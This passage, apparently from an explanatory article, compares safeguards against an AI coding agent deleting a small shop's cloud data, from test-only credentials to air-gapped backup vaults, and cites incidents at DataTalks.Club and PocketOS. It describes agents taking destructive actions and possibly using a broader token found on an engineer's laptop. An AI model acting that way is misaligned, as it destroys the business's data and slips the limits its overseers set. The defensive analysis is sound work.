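"Repairs" always means restoring data up to the last backup, so the shop could still lose a day of orders. The namespace column has the most gaps because most of these controls work at the level of the cloud account and don't apply inside the cluster. Switching the volumes' reclaim policy to `Retain` takes almost no effort and provides much of the missing protection.

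The narrow credential does best in the table, but it gives no protection if the agent finds a broader one. For a business this size, it would be sensible to combine a test-only credential for everyday work with an air-gapped vault for backups of the database, files and disks. The credential prevents most accidents, and the vault protects the backups even if nobody noticed a broader token on the engineer's laptop.

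There are figures for prompts, the weakest safeguard, but nobody seems to publish the share of companies that use locked vaults or separate backup accounts. The known cases aren't encouraging, since DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both depended on copies their cloud provider happened to hold. Grigorev has since added deletion protection, versioning and backups outside Terraform. He doesn't mention moving the backups to another account, so his credential can probably still delete all of them.
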